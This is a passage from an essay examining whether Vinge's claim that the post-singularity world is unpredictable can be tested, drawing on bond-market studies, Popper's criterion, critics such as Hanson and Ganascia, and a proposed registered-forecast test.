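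One explanation, from the economist Caleb Maresca, is that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may then expect to earn less, even though the economy grows faster, and so they save more. Another is that the gains go to rich people, who save a large part of what they get. A third is that faster growth would make the American government more likely to repay its debts. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. The data are not enough to choose between the other two.

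A follow-up study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compares releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. Faster progress in AI cannot by itself explain that difference.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reported the study's first results and answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. The second reading seems better supported, but it is also more modest. Investors probably react to news about AI, but the direction of the reaction is weak evidence of what they expect, since yields could fall because investors are pessimistic about growth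 or because millions of people are saving for the same reason as Gleave.

### A loan until 2126

In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's owner and a leading AI developer, borrowed £1 billion by selling a 100-year bond. No technology company had sold a bond that long since IBM and Motorola did in the 1990s. City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* reports that investors offered £9.5 billion. The bond pays 6.125% interest a year, according to *The 100-Year AI Bet* (2026) by the investment adviser GIS UK.

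It would be easy to conclude that these investors expect money, courts and Alphabet to exist in 2126, but the price depends very little on that year. At 6.125%, a pound due in 100 years is worth about a quarter of a penny today. If the bond sells for its face value, its worth to a buyer comes from these periods:

| Payments | Share of the bond's value today |
|---|---|
| Interest in years 1–20 | 70% |
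| Interest in years 21–50 | 25% |
| Interest in years 51–100 | 5% |
| Repayment in year 100 | 0.3% |

An investor who saw a 40% chance that all payments would stop for good after 20 years would lose, on average, 40% of the 30% of the bond's value that comes from later payments. She should therefore be willing to pay about £88 for a bond that would otherwise be worth £100. If she expected the payments to stop after 50 years instead, she would take off at most about £5.

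Some buyers also have a reason to ignore such risks. Pension funds buy very long bonds because they have promised to pay pensions for decades. If the pound became worthless, a fund's bonds would lose all their value, but so would the pensions it owed.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Market prices usually become accurate because people who know a price is wrong can make money by trading on it. This doesn't work well for predicting the end of money. A trader who is convinced that property law will collapse in 2040 cannot insure against it, because the payout would be in worthless dollars and no court would enforce the contract.

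An investor who expects a singularity to end the use of money could try to profit by borrowing now. If she borrows $1,000 for 20 years at 4%, she will owe about $2,190, but she won't have to repay it if money has ended by then. However, lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and if she is wrong she must repay it all. She could also bet that long-term interest rates will rise before 2040. That bet pays if other investors adopt her view while money still works, so it depends on their opinions. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than against, say, a boom in house building.

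Andrews and Farboodi show mathematically that some comparisons of prices contain no information about futures in which money doesn't matter. They use the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors value an extra unit of consumption in each possible future. It would be zero after human extinction, and could also be zero if everyone already had everything they wanted.

For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that money will still matter in 2046. One claim pays a dollar that year whatever happens. Another pays a dollar only if inflation has been low, which has a 50% chance if money still matters. Ignoring interest, the first claim is worth 60 cents today and the second 30 cents. If the chance that money will still matter falls to 30%, they are worth 30 and 15 cents. Both prices have halved, but their ratio is still two to one, so anyone who looks only at the ratio will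 miss the change.

Andrews and Farboodi found that, around the AI releases, the price of ordinary government bonds changed relative to that of inflation-linked bonds due at the same time, at least for bonds due in about nine years or more. A change in the chance that money will stop mattering therefore cannot be the whole reason yields fell.

The price of a single claim does depend on that chance, since the first claim fell from 60 cents to 30. But the price could also have fallen because investors had become more impatient or expected to be richer. Even if an investor could rule out those causes, she could not learn from the price what the futures without money were like, because the first claim is worth 60 cents today whether the other 40% of futures contain unlimited abundance or no people at all.

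## Whether the unpredictability claim is an unfalsifiable forecast

Market prices cannot settle whether the unpredictability claim is true, because they carry little information about futures in which money has no use. Some critics think no evidence could count against the claim. Others object that it contradicts itself, that Vinge exempted his own favourite forecasts from it, or that it discourages people from thinking about the future.

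### Calling a lottery unpredictable

Taken literally, the claim that nothing can be known about the future after the singularity refutes itself. If it is true, people know at least one thing about that future, which is that they can know nothing about it.

The contradiction in the unpredictability claim is easy to repair by reading the claim as one about what forecasters can find out. It then means that nobody living before the singularity can find evidence that would justify giving the possible later worlds unequal probabilities. People call a lottery draw unpredictable in the same sense. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, and before the draw no ticket buyer has grounds for thinking one more likely than another.

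People know that a lottery is unpredictable because they know how it works. The balls have the same size and weight, and the machine mixes them well. Someone who had never seen the machine could say that he didn't know which numbers would come up, but he couldn't say that nobody else knew, since the balls might be loaded. To know that the world after the singularity is unpredictable in the way a lottery is, Vinge would have to know something about how that world will come about, for example that superhuman minds will control nearly everything and that they are no more likely to have one goal than another. He would then already know a considerable amount about that world.

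Even a lottery, a standard example of an unpredictable event, allows good forecasts of some things. The chance that at least one of the six numbers will be even is about 98.7%, and the six numbers add up to 150 on average.

### What Vinge allowed himself to predict

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He could consistently give a date for the singularity while calling its aftermath unknowable, but the end of the human era is part of that aftermath. His forecast rules out a world in which superhuman minds exist but people still run their own affairs.

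Five years later Vinge accepted that humans and superhumans might live side by side. He even thought people might mistake a superhuman mind for "just another force of nature". Nobody can know whether such minds will end the human era if nobody can predict what they will do.

Vinge (2007) made another exception in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk about futures without a singularity. He repeated his comparison with the flatworm and the opera, but later recommended building settlements in space and added that these would probably be important after a singularity too, though "embedded in inconceivabilities". That is a forecast about life after a singularity, and people could not make it if they understood that future as little as a flatworm understands an opera.

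Vinge could reasonably defend this selectivity by saying that a few broad outcomes are foreseeable and the details are not, just as an engineer demolishing a chimney can be sure it will fall without knowing where each brick will land. But the engineer can explain why the fall is easier to predict than the positions of the bricks, whereas Vinge's reason for expecting the human era to end was mostly an analogy with animals. He argued that an intelligent machine would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

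The same analogy between superhuman minds and humans supports other forecasts. Humans took the best land for farms, mostly ignored the deep sea and kept a few species as pets. Anyone who trusts the analogy enough to predict the end of the human era should also give it some weight when predicting which resources superhuman minds will want. The defence therefore works only for someone who has given up the strong form of the unpredictability claim.

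### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper counted a theory as scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. One of his examples was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implies that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and finding none would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis, which could be used to explain a man who pushes a child into the water as easily as a man who drowns trying to save one, and so doesn't help predict what the next man will do.

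An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. "A white raven exists somewhere" is unfalsifiable because a birdwatcher who has seen a million black ravens may have missed the white one, but a single white raven would prove the claim. "Somebody will one day build a superintelligence" has the same form, because however many years pass without one, it could still arrive later. Adding a date makes the claim falsifiable, since "somebody will build a superintelligence before 2031" will be false if nobody has built one by then.

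The forecast "nobody will ever build a superintelligence" is falsifiable even though it gives no date, because building one would refute it. Being falsifiable doesn't make it more likely to be true, or make it sensible to believe until someone builds one.

The claim "nobody can forecast the world after the singularity" seems falsifiable. Like "no raven is white", it could be refuted by a single counterexample, in this case a forecaster who did well. But whether a success counts as a counterexample depends on how a singularity is defined, and Bostrom asked whether a predictable one would qualify. Suppose that superhuman machines direct nearly all research by 2045, and that people who registered forecasts in 2030 have accurately answered two hundred varied questions about that world, with a Brier score of 0.10. Anyone who defines a singularity by the presence of superhuman minds has to admit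 that the claim was wrong, but anyone who includes unpredictability in the definition can say that the singularity hasn't happened yet.

The second person can never lose the argument, but their claim no longer gives anyone a reason to expect that a world run by superhuman machines will be hard to forecast, since such a world might turn out not to be a singularity.

Vinge mostly avoided the mistake of making unpredictability true by definition. In 2007 he defined the singularity as the creation of beings who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which has nothing to do with forecasting. He did write that his comparison with the flatworm makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". But that phrase applies only to the inference that if later events are unimaginable, planning for them is impractical. The claim that they are unimaginable could still be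 wrong.

Vinge made the claim hard to test in a different way in the 1998 email debate. For planning purposes, he divided the future into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)". If a singularity can occur without anyone recognising it, nobody can tell whether a successful forecast was about the world before it or after it.

The word "useful" in the strong form creates another loophole, because a defender can dismiss each successful forecast as trivial after it comes true. Agreeing beforehand on which questions matter closes this loophole.

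### A claim that shrinks

In 1998, in one of the posts collected from Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Vinge's concept had shrunk to "big changes". He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come but would not defend them. Hanson compared him to Eric Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private opinions about when it would arrive.

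In a passage that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky called Vinge's view correct but too abstract, and said that a debate needed "a specific model using challengeable assumptions". Yudkowsky argued that his own analysis should count as support for Vinge's vision, since Vinge was busy. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge meant.

By Popper's standard, each successive version of the claim has less content because it rules out less. "Completely unknowable" rules out every successful forecast. "Qualitatively less understandable" rules out only a future whose progress people follow as easily as they followed past progress. "Big changes will come" rules out very little, though it could still be wrong. For instance, if superhuman minds moved to a neutron star and ignored the Earth, life here might hardly change.

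People ought to give up claims they can't defend, so retreating to a weaker claim is not a fault in itself. It becomes one if they defend the weaker claim in a debate and then return to the stronger one, as Vinge seems to have done.

### The charge of faith

Other critics have attacked the belief that a singularity will happen at all. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, examined how people justify believing in things that are momentous and unseen. Rationalists want a proof, or at least a good deductive argument, while empiricists want to perceive the thing directly. Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it.

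Bringsjord and Bringsjord found neither a sound argument for a singularity within a century nor any observation of one, and concluded that people who expect it are fideists, who believe on faith rather than reason. They thought this might be acceptable in religion but not in science or engineering. They also thought the observable evidence counted against the singularity, writing that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to communicate in ordinary language.

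That observation is now badly out of date. AI systems in 2026 hold long conversations, translate between languages and write working software from a spoken request. By the Bringsjords' standard, these abilities are some evidence for very capable machines, though they fall far short of a singularity.

Their three categories also leave out most of the reasons people have for expecting something new. In 1960 nobody could prove that a person would walk on the Moon, and nobody had seen it happen. But engineers who expected it within a few decades had calculations and working rockets, so it would be odd to call their belief faith.

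Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. In his view, planners who cannot run a decisive experiment should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He agreed that some people in the field relied on faith, but he didn't mind. He wrote that without some faith among entrepreneurs, there would be fewer failures but also fewer or later inventions.

The Bringsjords did not apply their categories to the unpredictability claim, but by those categories its strong form has less support than the singularity itself. Nobody has deduced or observed that the later world is unknowable, and Vinge admitted that he relied on intuition. The mild form is easier to defend. The Bringsjords allow for a moderate rationalist, who asks for one "evident" argument instead of a proof. Such a person might accept the mild form because strongly superhuman minds would probably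 have some thoughts that people could not follow.

### The date that stays thirty years away

In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, the French AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017) attacks the idea of a singularity and concludes that one will very probably never happen, according to an article in European Scientist. He likens people who expect it to medieval Christians who expected Christ to return at any moment. He also accuses Kurzweil of moving the date. In 1993, the predicted year of 2023 was thirty years away. By 2010 it was getting close, so Kurzweil moved the event a little over thirty years into the future again.

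The accusation is not quite fair to Kurzweil. The forecast of 1993 was Vinge's, and Kurzweil's book of 2005 already pointed to 2045. Two people who give different dates have not postponed anything. But Ganascia has noticed something real, as the forecasts mentioned in earlier sections show:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Latest date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | 35 |
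| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2030 | 37 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | 40 |
| Musk | 2026 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | 4 |
| Clark | 2026 | AI that can build its own successor (60% chance) | 2028 | Under 3 |

The three older forecasts all put the event, or the latest date for it, 35 to 40 years ahead, so nobody could check them for most of a working life. Vinge had heard this complaint by 1993 from the writer Charles Platt, who pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar years to avoid being "guilty of a relative-time ambiguity".

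The forecasts of 2026 don't fit Ganascia's pattern, because it will soon be clear whether they were right. They may fail as badly as Good's did, and both forecasters have a commercial interest in AI.

The comparison with medieval Christians helps explain why people might believe in a singularity for bad reasons, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Vinge suspected that a hope that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs" had drawn him to the subject. When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge replied that he felt the appeal but warned that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

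### Does the claim stop people thinking?

Sandberg complained that many discussions ended as soon as somebody said that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He also thought the claim made people feel helpless. Bostrom wrote that treating unpredictability as a defining feature of the singularity tends to create "a mental block". According to Hanson, many of Vinge's admirers regularly scolded others for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to scold the admirers instead.

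A discouraging claim can still be true, and sometimes it is useful. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this was impossible, so the Academy's decision had spared its members a century of reading proposals that could not have worked.

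The Academy had no proof in 1775, but it had a long record of failed attempts. There is no such record for the world after the singularity, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of it. Without a proof or a record of failure, ending the discussion is premature.

Bostrom points out that if we knew nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome. This applies to pessimists as well as optimists. Someone who thinks that world is completely unknowable can't argue that making AI systems honest will help the people in it, or that giving control to one company would make it worse.

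People who knew nothing about what would follow a singularity would still care whether it happens. A healthy person with a happy family might refuse to give up a familiar life for an unknown one, while someone dying of an incurable disease might reasonably take the chance. Someone who accepts the strong form of the claim can therefore consistently try to hasten or delay the singularity, but not to shape what comes after it.

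It is hard to say how much harm the claim has done. Hanson's report about Vinge's admirers is only one person's impression. The claim did not stop Hanson from writing a book about emulated people, or economists from forecasting what will happen to property. Vinge invented a fictional universe, the Zones, partly to try out different kinds of superhuman minds.

### What people can check already

Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 has a little over four years left to run. He said only that he would be "surprised" by an earlier or later date, so a miss would not strictly refute him. It would still count heavily against his view of the timing. Take a reader who starts out undecided between Vinge, whose surprise we can read as a 90% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and a sceptic who gives a 10% chance. If 2030 ends without superhuman intelligence,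 the reader's confidence in Vinge's view should fall from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 10\%$$

and if it arrives in time, their confidence should rise to 90%.

Vinge also listed signs, in 1993 and 1998, that would show whether the singularity was approaching. He added more in 2007, when he described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to use powerful hardware properly. In that scenario, the singularity still hasn't happened by 2040, and elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes ask what became of it.

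| Sign | What it would suggest | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting unemployment caused by automation | A singularity is coming | Nine in ten executives in a large survey reported no effect of AI on employment at their firms |
| Engineers build the largest systems by non-deterministic, biological methods | A singularity is coming | Partly true: developers train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their rules |
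| The best research groups no longer lack scientists and engineers | A singularity is coming | Partly true: AI does a growing share of research at AI companies, by their own figures |
| Radical ideas become commonplace within months | A singularity is coming | No agreed way to measure it |
| Hardware stops improving because its design becomes too complex | No singularity | Has not happened |
| Demand for advanced chips falls because nobody can exploit them | No singularity | Demand has grown |

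In 1993 Vinge expected any trouble with hardware design to show in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in the middle of that decade, mainly because the chips were getting too hot. But manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by using more processors at once.

Some signs are better evidence than others. Vinge noted that huge software projects would sometimes fail spectacularly whether or not a singularity was coming. If there is a 90% chance of such failures without a singularity and a 60% chance with one, seeing them should only slightly lower a person's confidence that a singularity is coming. He thought progress in the theory of programming was a better guide.

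On the whole the signs favour Vinge's expectations over his Age of Failed Dreams, although the absence of the unemployment he expected is a large exception. But the signs concern only the approach to a singularity. A forecaster could be right about every row of the table and still have no idea what the world will be like a year after superhuman minds take over research.

### A test for the years afterwards

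Testing the unpredictability claim requires forecasts about the world after the singularity, written down before it happens. The organisers of such a test would first need a definition of the singularity that does not mention forecasting. They could start with the one the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Superintelligence could also arrive without such an explosion, so the organisers might prefer a broader criterion. For example, they could date the singularity from when independent examiners agree that AI systems outperform the best human specialists in twenty listed fields and choose most of the research projects at the leading laboratories.

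Critics complained that enthusiasts never explain how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence. Vinge once answered them by suggesting another threshold, a machine that can pass for a person in a long written conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, while running at a much higher speed. This threshold is easier to check, but it would detect only weak superhumanity.

The questions would refer to a fixed time after the trigger, so that forecasters need not guess when the trigger will come. One question might be whether English courts will still enforce contracts between two people five years after the trigger. Others might be whether more than half of French adults will have paid work, or whether the world's largest computing centre will be on Earth. Forecasters would give their probabilities now, and the organisers would publish them with the date. The written record matters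 because people are prone to hindsight bias. Vinge joked that if there has been no singularity by 2050, most analysts will say this was obvious all along.

When the time came, the organisers would work out the forecasters' Brier score, B, and compare it with the score of some benchmark:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

A forecaster who scores 0.15 against a benchmark of 0.20 has a skill of 0.25, and one who matches the benchmark has a skill of zero.

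The obvious benchmark is a base rate from history. If courts have stopped enforcing contracts in 5% of past five-year periods, the benchmark forecast for that question is 5%. But after a singularity this benchmark could be far too easy to beat. If every question has a base rate of 5% and 60% of the changes happen, the base rates score

$$0.6 \times 0.95^2 + 0.4 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.54$$

and someone who knows nothing and answers "50%" every time beats them comfortably with 0.25. A forecaster should therefore have to beat both the base rates and the constant 50%. If a group chosen in advance did so on a long and varied list of questions, the strong form would be false. If the group failed, the strong form would gain some support, but a better group might still have succeeded.

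The same people could also answer similar questions about five ordinary years before the trigger. If they did much worse on the questions about the later world, that would support the mild form, at least as it applies to prediction.

Luck is a bigger problem when the answers to the questions are correlated, as they will be here. If the law collapses, the answers about contracts, land, pensions and banks will all change together. Suppose someone answers each question by tossing a coin and claims to be 80% sure every time. To score better than 0.25 on a hundred independent questions, he has to get at least 66 right, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. If the questions instead fall into ten groups of ten, with the answers in each group always going the same way, and he tosses the coin once per group, he has to get at least seven groups right. The chance of that is about 17%.

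Several things could defeat the test altogether:

- The trigger may never occur, in which case the forecasts remain unmarked for ever.
- People may disagree about whether it has occurred. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) allows that in a soft takeoff the exact beginning and end may be a matter of debate.
- The questions may stop making sense. "Do most adults have paid work?" has no clear answer if people can copy themselves and merge the copies again at the end of the day.
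- A superintelligence may read the published forecasts and decide to make them come true, or to make them fail.
- Nobody may be left to do the marking.

Discarding the questions that no longer make sense would make forecasters look more accurate than they are, because those are the cases where the world has become strangest. It would be fairer to ask forecasters at the outset how likely each question is to have a clear answer, and to score that forecast too. The possibility that nobody will be left is harder to deal with, because people can see the results only in futures that people survive, and those may well be the more orderly and predictable ones.

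Even a perfect test of the claim would cover only one singularity. Vinge regretted in 2007 that humanity has "essentially one experiment to observe" for judging the risks to its own future. Doctors, by contrast, have learned which habits damage the heart by following thousands of residents of one Massachusetts town for decades in the Framingham study.

Forecasters could get some of the same advantage by testing one field at a time. Before AI overtakes the best human mathematicians, for example, they could register forecasts about how many people will be paid to do mathematics five years later, and whether journals will still use human referees. They could do the same for surgery, law and chip design. People would still control most of the world around each field, so success would not prove that anyone can forecast a singularity. But if forecasts kept failing in field after field in the years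 after AI overtook the human experts, Vinge's claim would be supported by a record of failed attempts, which does not exist now.
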